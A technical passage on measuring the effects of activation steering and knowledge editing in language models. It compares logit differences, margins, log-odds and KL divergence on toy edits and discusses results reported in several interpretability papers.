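The pairwise difference for Edit C improved by 1.10 even though "Canberra" became slightly less likely, so the improvement came entirely from "Sydney" becoming less likely. But "Sydney" also became less likely under Edit A, because probabilities add up to 1 and a gain for "Canberra" has to lower the probability of other answers. A drop in the wrong answer's probability is therefore not evidence of damage by itself. The warning sign is that the target's log-probability hardly rose, which also happened under Edit B.

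The margin can show the same false success, as when Edit C moves it from −1 to +0.1. But damage can change the margin's size more easily than its sign. If damage only shrinks all the logits towards a common value, a negative margin approaches 0 without crossing it. Edit C makes the margin positive only because it also leaves "Canberra" 0.1 above the other tokens.

The change in margin is most misleading where the model was most wrong. If the target starts 10 logits behind, a vector that completely flattens the distribution improves the margin by 10, five times as much as Edit A did. Averaging over many such prompts could make a destructive vector score better than a useful one.

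Heimersheim and Nanda compare the scores in a table, again using John and Mary:

| Score | Continuous | Tracks the model's confidence linearly | Compares Mary with John, however likely a name is | Can rise falsely when the model breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single logit | Yes | Typically | Yes | Maybe |
| Log-probability | Yes | Not near a probability of 1 | No | No |
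| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy, rank and other discrete scores | No | No | No | No |

The logit difference has the desired property in the first three columns and is the only score with a plain "yes" in the last. The "yes" for a single logit in the third column seems too favorable, because the same paper warns that a lone logit can pick up components that raise many logits at once. A component that raises the logit of every name would also raise the logit of "Mary".

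The table has no row for the margin over the strongest wrong token. That margin would match the logit difference in the first and last columns, but in the two middle columns it would match only if the strongest wrong token stayed the same and was a name.

Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, has a similar problem because common versions depend only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred response's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected one's falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The preferred response goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely, even though its own probability has halved. This effect is known as likelihood displacement.

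### One fixed competitor or the strongest one

Edit B ties with Edit A on the pairwise difference to "Sydney", but its margin stays at −1 because "Melbourne" has replaced "Sydney" as the strongest wrong token.

Changing the steering strength α wouldn't help. Suppose the vector adds 2α to the logit for "Canberra" and 4α to the logit for "Melbourne", so that α = 1 gives Edit B.

| α | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Pairwise difference to Sydney | Margin |
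|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 10 | +3 | −3 |

The margin peaks at 0, where the three cities tie, so no steering strength puts "Canberra" ahead of both rivals. The pairwise difference still keeps rising, and a paper that summarised the vector by the slope of that line would report steady progress.

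The margin behaves this way because it is the smallest of all the pairwise differences:

margin = min (z(t) − z(j)), where j runs over the wrong tokens.

If the steering vector is added just before the unembedding matrix, the gap between the intended answer's logit and each wrong answer's logit is linear in the steering strength α. The margin is the smallest of these gaps, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave, so once the margin starts to fall, increasing α lowers it further. This isn't guaranteed when the vector is added at earlier layers, because the gaps are no longer linear in α.

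Choosing the strongest wrong token before steering, even by a sensible rule such as using the model's original answer, turns the margin back into a pairwise difference between the correct token and one fixed wrong token.

Measuring the margin over one fixed wrong answer causes less trouble in patching, because the experiment's two prompts determine which answers to compare. If the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the obvious comparison is between "Rome" and "Paris". According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the patched run's output typically falls between the outputs of the two original runs, so a third city is unlikely to be the top answer.

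Steering a factual answer often starts from one bare prompt, with no second prompt to limit the output. Steering is also likely to raise the scores of related wrong answers along with the target's. For example, the top five tokens for Todd and colleagues' country-capital vector were five different capitals.

### What the margin gives up

Using the strongest competitor makes the score less smooth. In the table above, the margin rises by 2 per unit of strength until α reaches 0.5, then falls by 2 per unit. Such kinks affect training a steering vector by gradient descent on the margin, because each step depends only on the target and the current strongest wrong token. Once training has pushed "Sydney" down far enough, "Melbourne" becomes the strongest wrong token and the direction of the next step changes abruptly.

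The margin is also harder to divide among a model's components. For Edit B, the change in the margin is

(5 − 6) − (3 − 4) = 0,

where the first bracket compares "Canberra" with "Melbourne" and the second compares it with "Sydney". Each comparison has its own vector d, so no single direction in the residual stream accounts for the change. One remedy is to report the pairwise difference for several plausible wrong answers. Here that would give +1 for "Sydney" and −1 for "Melbourne". An experimenter can split each of these numbers among components, and the smallest is the margin, provided that the list includes the strongest wrong token.

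Another remedy is to replace the strongest wrong token with all of the wrong tokens together. If only one answer is acceptable, this gives the logarithm of the target's odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = z(t) − log Σ exp(z(j)), where j runs over the wrong tokens.

This score has no kinks. Adding 2 to the target's logit alone always raises the score by 2, so it keeps the margin's advantage over probability. Its results on the toy edits are also more sensible.

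| | Margin | Log-odds of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −1 | −1.19 |
| Edit A | +1 | +0.81 |
| Edit B | −1 | −1.14 |
| Edit C | +0.1 | −1.29 |

Edit C now counts as a slight loss, but 0 no longer marks the point where greedy decoding switches to the target. The log-odds are positive only when the target's probability exceeds 0.5, and a token can rank first with much less than that. If 49,999 of a model's 50,000 tokens were tied exactly 0.1 below the target, the margin would be +0.1 and the target's probability about 0.00002.

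The strongest wrong token may also not be an answer at all. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", a model gives "the" a logit of 5, "Canberra" 4.5 and "Sydney" 3. It might then write "the city of Canberra", which is correct. The margin is −0.5, although the logit for "Canberra" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "Sydney". A vector that made the model more likely to name a city immediately would improve the margin without making the model better at choosing the right city, so the cancellation that makes logit differences attractive no longer works.

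The experimenter can solve this by allowing only cities from a fixed list as competitors. Any city missing from the list could beat the target unnoticed, as "Melbourne" did when "Sydney" was the only competitor. Readers need to know about the restriction, because a positive margin over the listed cities doesn't guarantee that the model writes the target next.

### The pairwise habit in knowledge editing

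A widely used score in knowledge editing has the same weakness as the pairwise difference. CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether an editing method can replace a true fact with a false one. Its efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) still uses this definition and describes the comparison as common practice. It also applies the comparison to reworded versions of each prompt, and reverses it for neighbourhood prompts.

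Efficacy depends only on whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, that is, on the sign of their pairwise difference. It therefore leaves out the size of that difference and the probability of any other answer. Suppose an edit is meant to change the capital of Australia from "Canberra" to "Perth", and the edited model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60, "Perth" 0.05 and "Canberra" 0.04. The edit counts as a success, even though greedy decoding would produce "Sydney".

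Liu, Gu and colleagues avoid the problem in their paper on hyperspheres by replacing the pairwise score with top-1 accuracy. An edit that ranks the new answer first also ranks it above the old one, so top-1 accuracy can't exceed the pairwise score on the same edits. The gap between the two scores is the share of edits like Edit B, which rank the new answer above the old one but below something else.

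Neither paper's main results give both scores for the same edits, so they don't measure that gap directly. *MetaKE* does use top-1 accuracy for a second collection of facts, ZsRE, and the contrast between the two collections is striking. These are the efficacy results from *MetaKE* after 2,000 edits, in per cent:

| Editing method and model | CounterFact, new answer above old | ZsRE, new answer ranked first |
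|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 49.70 | 0.24 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 46.15 | 0.71 |
| ROME, LLaMA3 (8B) | 66.18 | 1.28 |
| PRUNE, LLaMA3 (8B) | 66.82 | 0.52 |

The two columns come from different facts, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the gap. But they are consistent with a model broken by repeated edits, in which the new answer would beat the old one about half the time by luck and hardly ever rank first in the whole vocabulary. MEND's other two CounterFact scores on GPT2-XL are also close to chance, at 49.62% on reworded prompts and 50.42% on neighbourhood prompts.

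An unedited model that has learned the true facts should score well below 50% on CounterFact efficacy, because it gives the true answer a higher probability than the new one. Breaking that model would therefore raise its score towards 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false success, which makes an efficacy of 50% or 60% very weak evidence that an edit worked. Top-1 accuracy has a much lower baseline. In tests by Liu, Gu and colleagues, the unedited LLaMA3 ranked the new answer first on 0.49% of CounterFact prompts.

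Both papers test some of the same methods, so their results can be roughly compared. AlphaEdit restricts each weight change to protect existing knowledge, and Liu, Gu and colleagues propose SPHERE. *MetaKE* tests both methods after 2,000 edits to LLaMA3 (8B), and Liu, Gu and colleagues test them after 15,000. Both papers score ZsRE by top-1 accuracy, but they score CounterFact differently. The figures are again efficacy in per cent.

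| | ZsRE, 2,000 edits (top-1) | ZsRE, 15,000 edits (top-1) | CounterFact, 2,000 edits (pairwise) | CounterFact, 15,000 edits (top-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 94.27 | 86.64 | 99.23 | 4.37 |
| SPHERE | 94.25 | 90.01 | 99.75 | 52.89 |

On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scores about 8 points lower after the larger number of edits and SPHERE about 4 points lower. On CounterFact, where the scoring method also changes, the differences are about 95 and 47 points. The change in scoring method shouldn't be treated as the whole reason for AlphaEdit's larger difference on CounterFact, because the edited model had probably broken down. The similarity between its generated text and reference passages fell from 30.25 after 2,000 CounterFact edits to 4.71 after 15,000.

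SPHERE's similarity to the reference passages was about the same in both papers, at 28.67 and 30.89, so the change in scoring may explain much of its lower efficacy. But its fluency, which measures how little the text repeats itself, was lower after 15,000 edits, at 552 compared with 617.

The two papers' results are also inconsistent in places. PRUNE scores 0.52% on ZsRE after 2,000 edits in one paper and 10.35% after 15,000 in the other, though more edits should not have raised the score. The comparison suggests that pairwise efficacy misses many failures, but it isn't reliable enough to show how many. For one-token answers, running the edited model once per prompt gives every logit needed for both scores, so a paper could report the gap between them with almost no extra work.

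## The case for comparing the whole output distribution

The margin compares the target with one competitor at a time, so it can miss most of what steering does to the rest of the vocabulary. A fourth edit to the toy model shows how much that can leave out. Edit D adds 2 to the logit of "Canberra", as Edit A does, and also swaps the logits of "Sydney" and "Paris". These are the resulting probabilities:

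| Token | Unsteered | Edit A | Edit D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.234 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Sydney | 0.636 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| Melbourne | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| the | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Paris | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.255 |

"Canberra" has rank 1, a probability of 0.693 and a margin of +1 under both edits. Its pairwise difference to "Sydney" makes Edit D look better, at +5 compared with +1 for Edit A. But the KL divergence is 0.446 nats for Edit A and 2.945 nats for Edit D. KL divergence includes every token, so an experimenter can use it to detect the change to "Paris" without having thought to check that token.

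The two edits produce the right answer equally often, so someone who cares only about this prompt has no reason to prefer Edit A. The rise of "Paris" matters because a vector that makes it a likely answer to a question about Australia may be promoting capital cities in general, as the country-capital vector of Todd and colleagues did, and could do the same on other prompts.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* gives another reason to look at the whole distribution. In some earlier work on steering, researchers tried to change one logit difference, such as the one between "king" and "queen", while leaving another, such as the one between "king" and "King", alone. The probabilities of "king" and "King" can still change when their logit difference is fixed, because every logit in the vocabulary enters the softmax sum.

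The main objection to KL is that it doesn't distinguish wanted from unwanted change, because successful steering also raises it. A vector that does nothing has a perfect KL of 0, and the failed Edit B has a higher KL than the successful Edit A.

### Separating the target from everything else

Simple algebra answers much of this objection. Let p be the target's probability before steering and q its probability afterwards. Take the other tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the distribution P′ before steering and Q′ after it. For every token i except the target,

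P(i) = (1 − p) × P′(i) and Q(i) = (1 − q) × Q′(i).

Substitute these into the definition of KL and collect the terms:

KL(P‖Q) = [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))] + (1 − p) × KL(P′‖Q′).

This instance of the chain rule for KL follows from the definition and holds for any two distributions. The square brackets contain the target part, which is the KL between two-outcome distributions in which the next token either is the target or isn't. The rest is the off-target part, which is 0 only if the other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

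| | KL(P‖Q) | Target part | Off-target part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0 |
| Edit B | 1.149 | below 0.001 | 1.149 |
| Edit C | 0.607 | below 0.001 | 0.606 |
| Edit D | 2.945 | 0.446 | 2.499 |

The off-target part can't be negative, so the target part is the smallest KL that any edit could have while moving the target from p to q. Raising "Canberra" from 0.234 to 0.693 requires a KL of at least 0.446 nats, and Edit A's KL is no larger than that. Nearly all of the KL for Edits B and C comes from changes among the other tokens, because the probability of "Canberra" barely moved.

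The target part doesn't show whether the target's probability rose or fell, because it can be positive in either case. Under Edit C, it is positive even though the probability fell from 0.234 to 0.216. The experimenter therefore still has to report p and q.

Researchers use the same split in knowledge distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger model's output probabilities, usually by minimising the KL between the two models' distributions. *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2022) separates that KL into a term for the correct class and a weighted term for the remaining classes, so researchers can study the two separately.

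The least possible change also matters when an experimenter sets a limit on KL. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), for example, derives a bound on the KL between the steered and unsteered outputs and uses it to limit the strength of the vector. On a factual prompt, a limit on total KL also limits success. With a limit of 0.1 nats, no vector could raise "Canberra" from 0.234 to more than about 0.45, even if it changed nothing else. Limiting only the off-target part of the KL would avoid this.

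If the prompt has several accepted answers, the split needs a third term. Let s and s′ be the total probability of the accepted answers before and after steering. The KL is the two-outcome KL between s and s′, plus s times the KL among the accepted answers, plus (1 − s) times the KL among the wrong ones. *CAKD* (2024), another paper on distillation, similarly separates a set of classes from the rest.

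Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" at 0.30 and "Italy" at 0.25, and steering changes these to 0.50 and 0.05 without affecting any other token. The KL is 0.249 nats, but the share of correct samples is still 0.55. All of the KL falls in the term for changes among the accepted answers. An experimenter who accepted only "Rome" would count 0.167 nats of it as off-target change.

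### How the weight can hide off-target change

The factor (1 − p) gives off-target changes less weight when the target was already likely. If the unsteered model gave the target a probability of 0.99, swapping two other tokens as thoroughly as Edit D does would add only 0.03 nats. *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) criticizes the same factor in distillation because it limits what the small model can learn from the other classes.

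For steering, the factor is reasonable if KL is meant to describe what a user will see, since tokens with a combined probability of 0.01 rarely appear. It is less suitable for finding side effects. Reporting KL(P′‖Q′) without the factor solves that problem but can make shifts in probability among very unlikely tokens look serious. The experimenter can report both numbers.

### What each direction of KL penalises

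KL(P‖Q), where P is the unsteered distribution and Q the steered one, is large when steering makes a likely token very unlikely, while KL(Q‖P) is large when steering makes an unlikely token likely. The two directions can therefore give very different values for the same successful edit. The table below gives the least possible KL for four changes in the target's probability.

| Target before | Target after | Least KL(P‖Q) | Least KL(Q‖P) |
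|---|---|---|---|
| 0.234 | 0.9 | 1.24 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 2.29 | 5.89 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 12.11 |
| 0.234 | 0.9999 | 6.51 | 1.45 |

KL(Q‖P) keeps growing as the target answer's starting probability falls, so a penalty on it discourages steering towards answers to which the model gives very low probability, including deliberately false ones. KL(P‖Q) changes little with the starting probability once that probability is small, but it keeps growing as the target's probability approaches 1, because steering then has to push the probability of every other token towards 0.

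Both directions of the KL divergence have an off-target part. In KL(Q‖P), its weight is (1 − q) rather than (1 − p), so it counts for less the more successful the steering is.

| | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.446 | 0.472 |
| Edit B | 1.149 | 1.169 |
| Edit C | 0.607 | 0.823 |
| Edit D | 2.945 | 1.473 |

The difference is largest for Edit D. The KL among the four other tokens is 3.263 in either direction, because the edit swaps the relative probabilities of two of them. KL(P‖Q) multiplies that by 0.766, the total probability of those tokens before steering, while KL(Q‖P) multiplies it by 0.307, their total probability after steering. An experimenter looking for side effects of a strong vector should prefer KL(P‖Q), which puts the unsteered distribution first, or leave out the weight.

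### Steering with the least change in KL

KL can also guide the search for a vector. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* starts with a linear probe that takes the inner product of the final-layer activation h with a vector β and converts the result into the probability of a concept. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to h until the probe gives the desired probability. Many other activations give the same probability, and the paper's method uses the one with the smallest KL(P‖Q).

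The solution involves the average unembedding row, m(h) = Σ P(i) w(i), which weights each token's row by the token's probability. If the steered activation is h′, the gradient of the KL with respect to h′ is m(h′) − m(h). At the minimum, this gradient has to point along β, since any other component would allow a further reduction without changing the probe's reading. Hence

m(h′) = m(h) + tβ for some number t.

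The probe vector should be added to the average row instead of to the activation. The paper calls this dual steering and calls the ordinary method, h′ = h + tβ, Euclidean steering.

The proof that dual steering protects other behaviour uses a split much like the one above, but with pairs of tokens. For a change from male to female terms, "father" and "mother" form a pair, while "friend" is neutral. The concept distribution describes how probability divides between male and female terms. The off-target distribution treats each pair as a single item and keeps every neutral token separate. If the concept divides every pair in the same proportion, then

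KL(P‖Q) = (unsteered probability of all pairs) × KL(concept) + KL(off-target).

A fixed probe reading fixes the concept distribution, which makes the first product constant. Minimizing the total KL therefore also minimizes the off-target KL. This doesn't work for KL(Q‖P), where the weight is the steered probability of all pairs, so an edit can lower the total by moving probability out of the pairs. The paper links this to the leakage observed under Euclidean steering. In its example, a sentence ends with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the vector should turn "maintain" into "maintains". Euclidean steering gave substantial probability to the unrelated token "to" during this change.

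If "Sydney" and "Canberra" are the only pair, Edit A has an off-target KL of 0.044 under the pair-based definition, not 0. Under this definition, all of the probability "Canberra" gains should come from "Sydney", but Edit A also lowered "Melbourne" from 0.086 to 0.035. An edit that moved probability only from "Sydney" to "Canberra" would have an off-target KL of 0 but a total KL of 0.559, more than Edit A's 0.446. The pair-based definition makes sense when the experimenter wants to replace one particular wrong answer. If any wrong answer may lose probability, the chain-rule split is simpler and doesn't require a choice of pair.

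### The comparison on Gemma-3-4B

The researchers compared the two methods on Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google. They collected over 300 pairs of verb forms or translations and took contexts from 10,000 web texts. They kept a context if the model's top three tokens all belonged to the same side of the pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. The vectors changed a base verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, or an English word to a French one. Each run continued until the probability of the target concept reached 0.9999.

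Dual and Euclidean steering both reached the target concept, so the researchers compared their side effects. They measured the total probability of the pairs, which should stay constant; KL(unsteered ‖ steered) for the off-target distribution; and the change in the ranking of the off-target items. Dual steering did better on all three measures, but the gap varied by direction. For some directions, Euclidean steering also kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant and the off-target KL low.

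In those cases the ranking could still change considerably, which is why the paper doesn't rely on KL alone. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.29, and steering swaps them. The KL is only 0.0003 nats. If they were the two most likely tokens, greedy decoding would now write a different word. The paper's rank score detects this change:

rank difference = Σ P(z) × |1/(rank of z after steering) − 1/(rank of z before steering)|,

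where the sum runs over the off-target items and P(z) is the unsteered probability. The swap scores 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.295. Like mean reciprocal rank, the score hardly registers moves far down the list.

These results don't show that dual steering would be good at correcting facts. The experiments cover only the final layer, and none of the language-model concepts is a factual answer. The experiments also use only contexts where the model is already likely to produce the right kind of word, which makes the task easier. The theory assumes that a given probe reading always corresponds to the same concept probability, but steered activations usually had a lower concept probability than ordinary text with the same reading.

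Confident predictions cause another difficulty. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", a small step in the average row can only move between the rows for those two words, not towards "mother". A model that is almost certain of "Sydney" would have the same problem. The researchers add a small correction term, which at first spreads the probability over more tokens.

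### Comparing vectors at equal success

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. It shows that the KL caused by a small intervention grows roughly with the square of the intervention's size. In the toy model, adding 0.1 to the logit of "Canberra" gives a KL of 0.0009, and adding 0.2 gives 0.0037. The square rule is less accurate for larger changes, and predicts a KL of 0.36 for Edit A when the actual value is 0.446.

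Weak steering therefore looks almost free of side effects, and one vector can have a lower KL than another just because the experimenter used it at a lower strength. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the strength until the two methods being compared reach the same concept probability on the same context, at levels of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They then remove the concept's tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities and compute the KL between the resulting distributions, which corresponds to KL(P′‖Q′) without the weight.

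An experimenter could do the same with facts by tuning each vector until "Canberra" has a probability of 0.5. The target part of the KL would then be the same for every vector, so any difference in the total would come from off-target changes.

The table gives the median ratio of each older method's off-target KL to that of FishBack. ActAdd is the method of Turner and colleagues.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
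|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Lowest of five older methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

All the medians favour FishBack, but the ratios vary a lot between cases. Against contrastive activation addition on GPT-2 Small, FishBack had the lower off-target KL in 69% of cases. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested, the advantage of the new geometry over an otherwise identical Euclidean version was no longer significant. Wang and colleagues also tested only verb forms. Their comparison excludes any case in which one of the methods failed to reach the required level, so frequent outright failures don't count against a method.

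### Measuring movement towards the steered output

Plain KL measures how far the output has moved but not where it has gone. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use a directional version in an appendix. They study vectors that make models refuse requests or stop refusing, and they use patching to find the connections inside the model that carry the vector's effect. If P is the unsteered output, S the fully steered output and X the output of a patched run, their score is

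directional KL = KL(P‖X) − KL(S‖X).

The score rises when X moves away from P and towards S. If the score were KL(P‖X) alone, a patch that moves the output away from both P and S could look important.

Cheng and colleagues ranked the connections in Gemma 2 2B by this score and by logit difference, then tested how much of the steering effect the top-ranked connections could reproduce. The two scores performed about equally well. The researchers also tried ignoring text positions where steering had changed the output by less than a threshold. Results were slightly better with a threshold of 1 and slightly worse with a threshold of 5, perhaps because the higher threshold left only 2,423 of 153,896 positions. The researchers kept logit difference as their main score.

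This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper defines the share of the effect reproduced by logit difference too. There is also a mathematical reason to expect it. Write out both KL terms, and everything that depends on X reduces to

Σ (S(i) − P(i)) × z(i),

where z(i) is the logit of token i in the patched run. The weights S(i) − P(i) add up to 0, so the softmax sum of X cancels, just as it does in a logit difference. Directional KL is therefore a constant plus a weighted combination of logits, with the largest weights on the tokens whose probabilities steering changed most. If steering only moves probability from one token to another, directional KL is their logit difference multiplied by the amount moved, plus the constant.

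Directional KL therefore has some of the same blind spots. If Edit A serves as the desired output S in the toy model, the score is −0.472 for the unsteered model, −0.155 for Edit C, +0.240 for Edit B and +0.446 for Edit A itself. This order is more sensible than that of plain KL, which is higher for Edit B than for Edit A. But Edit B still gets a clearly positive score even though the model would write "Melbourne", because that token has a weight of only −0.05. Cheng and colleagues could take the ideal output distribution from the fully steered run, but an experimenter evaluating a new vector would have to decide what it should be.

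### KL on text without a target

The objection that successful steering raises KL does not apply if the experimenter measures KL on text that steering should not affect. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, an early study of steering for truthfulness. They added vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads and tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They also measured the KL between the next-token distributions with and without the vectors on ordinary web text, and treated a lower value as a sign that the model's behaviour had changed less.

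"Inference-Time Intervention" tested several steering directions on LLaMA-7B and tuned the strength separately for each. The success score below is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Direction of the vector | Truthful × informative (%) | KL on web text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 0 |
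| Random | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Weights of a truthfulness probe | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Mean of true answers minus mean of false ones | 42.3 | 0.27 |

The random direction has the best KL of the three vectors, although it does almost nothing. The KL column is therefore informative only alongside the success score, where it shows how much the output distribution changed to achieve the improvement. The size of this change also varied between models. In a separate test, the success score rose from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca with a KL of 0.61, and from 51.5% to 74.0% on Vicuna with a KL of 1.41.

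KL was most useful when Li and colleagues changed how they selected the places to intervene, because it showed a problem that the truthfulness score alone didn't. Choosing individual entries of the activations instead of whole attention heads raised the share of truthful answers from 45.1% to 55.3%, but it also raised the KL on web text from 0.27 to 1.95 and lowered the score that includes informativeness from 42.3% to 39.2%.

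The choice of text can also make KL look too favourable. Fine-tuning the model on the same kind of questions gave a KL of just 0.01, partly because Li and colleagues alternated that training with further training on Open Web Text, the collection they used to measure KL.

When steering targets a single fact, ordinary web text is a weak test for side effects, because very little of it concerns closely related facts such as other capital cities. Measuring KL on neighbourhood prompts would test much more directly whether steering also changes those related answers.

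## Which measurement to believe when they disagree

All the measurements come from the same logits, so some disagreements can only come from a bug. For example, a target with a probability of 0.6 must have rank 1, so a program that reports rank 2 has a bug. Other disagreements are real and show what the vector did.

### What each measurement implies about the others

If a prompt has one accepted answer, the target has rank 1 exactly when its margin is positive, barring ties. With several accepted answers, rank and margin can disagree. Suppose "Italy" and "Rome" are both accepted completions of "The Colosseum is in", and a model ranks "Italy" first and "Rome" second. "Rome" still has a positive margin, because the margin excludes other accepted answers.

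The margin also limits the target's probability. If the target has probability p and margin m, the strongest wrong token has probability p × exp(−m). The two can't add up to more than 1, so

p ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

The probability is lowest when every other token ties with the strongest wrong one. With V tokens in the vocabulary and one accepted answer, this gives

p ≥ 1 / (1 + (V − 1) exp(−m)).

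These are the limits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| Margin | Lowest possible probability | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.000007 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.99995 |

A margin of 1 guarantees that greedy decoding writes the target, but the probability of sampling it could be anywhere from almost zero to 73%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, only a margin above about 10.8, the natural logarithm of the 49,999 other tokens, guarantees a probability over 0.5. The lowest probabilities are unlikely in a working model, which usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens, but a destructive steering vector can bring a model close to them.

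Given the target's probability, the margin is at least the target's log-odds and at most the log-odds plus 10.8. A probability above 0.5 therefore guarantees rank 1. At rank r, the target's probability can be at most 1/r, so a target with a probability of 0.3 must have rank 3 or better.

KL divergence limits how far the target's probability can have moved. If steering changes it from p to q, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives

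|q − p| ≤ √(KL / 2).

Edit A had a KL of 0.446 nats, which limits the change in probability to at most 0.472, and the actual change was 0.459. A KL of 0.005 nats limits it to at most 0.05. Ranks can still change when the KL is tiny, and a large KL doesn't indicate what happened to the target, as with Edit B.

### Four disagreements and what to check

The measurements agree about Edit A, but the other edits produced more awkward combinations.

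| What the measurements show | Example | Likely cause | What to inspect next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairwise difference rises but the margin doesn't | Edit B | Another wrong token beat the target | The steered model's top ten tokens |
| The target reaches rank 1 but its probability falls | Edit C | Steering flattened the distribution | The log-probability of each answer, and the total probability of the top few tokens |
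| The target's probability rises but its rank stays the same | A rise from 0.007 to 0.475 at rank 2 | Partial progress | The margin at several strengths, and the probabilities of unrelated tokens |
| The target has rank 1 but the off-target KL is large | Edit D | The answer is right but steering disturbed many other probabilities, or a few likely ones | The tokens that gained or lost most, then neighbourhood prompts |

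The problem in the first row is common in practice. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to redirect factual answers in Gemma-2-2B. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified features, which are learned directions in the model's activations, and grouped them by concept. They then suppressed the features for the original entity and amplified those for another, which amounts to steering with many vectors at once. These are their results at a fixed strength, using every group of features:

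| Answer requested | Swaps | Target overtook the original answer | Median rank of target | Text contained the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capital | 2,450 | 98.2% | 5 | 31.4% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 96.7% | 17 | 6.7% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 97.0% | 26 | 23.5% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 97.8% | 70 | 4.4% |

The pairwise comparison in the third column makes the method look nearly perfect, but it is lenient because it counts a swap as successful if the target scored higher than the original answer at any position in the generated text. Suppressing the original answer was often enough to meet this criterion. When Birardi and Paulo used randomly chosen features instead, the target still scored higher on 69% to 89% of swaps, although at most 4.6% of the texts contained it.

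Their margin has a similar weakness, because it can be positive even when the target doesn't rank first in the whole vocabulary. On the book prompts it averaged +6.70, although the target's median rank was 17. They compared the target only with the other answers in their dataset, which covers ten books, and took the highest value over the generated text.

Checking which token ranked first can suggest how to fix a failed swap. In one swap that should have produced Topeka, the capital of Kansas, the model answered "Hutchinson", another city in Kansas. The features apparently represented cities in Kansas generally, and changing the strength didn't help. In a swap towards Oklahoma, the first token at high strength was a fragment of programming code. Reducing the strength to a quarter produced "Oklahoma City".

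Steering can also make an ordinary word more likely than either answer. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* moved a final-layer activation in a straight line from a context that calls for "Paris" to one that calls for "Berlin". Around the midpoint, both cities lost probability, while words that suited both contexts, such as "the" and "called", gained it. The logit difference between the cities changes steadily along such a line, so it can't be used to detect this loss of probability.

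*Test, then Route* (2026) guards against the flattening in the second row. It studies how models follow conditional rules in a prompt when there are two possible answers, and it counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two answers have a combined probability of at least 0.30. An even spread over 50,000 tokens would give the two answers a combined probability of 0.00004, so a patch that flattens the distribution this much fails the test.

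With this threshold, a third token can still be the most likely. Under Edit B, "Canberra" and "Sydney" have a combined probability of 0.33, but "Melbourne" has 0.66. A threshold above two thirds would prevent this, because the more likely of the two answers would then have a probability above one third, and every other token would have less than one third.

The state-capital swaps also support checking each answer separately. In some of them, the logits of both the target and the original answer fell, but the target's logit was still higher. The generated text contained the target in 24.8% of those cases, compared with 44% of cases where the target's logit had risen and the original answer's had fallen. Birardi and Paulo used raw logits for this, but log-probabilities are safer because they have no arbitrary baseline.

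The third row is ambiguous because mild damage can also look like partial progress. Halving every logit in the toy model moves the margin of "Canberra" from −1 to −0.5 and raises its probability by 11%, but the probability of "Paris" rises about fivefold, from 0.012 to 0.058. If unrelated tokens gain proportionally more than the target, the vector is probably flattening the distribution. Raising the steering strength helps to confirm this, because flattening alone can't make the margin positive.

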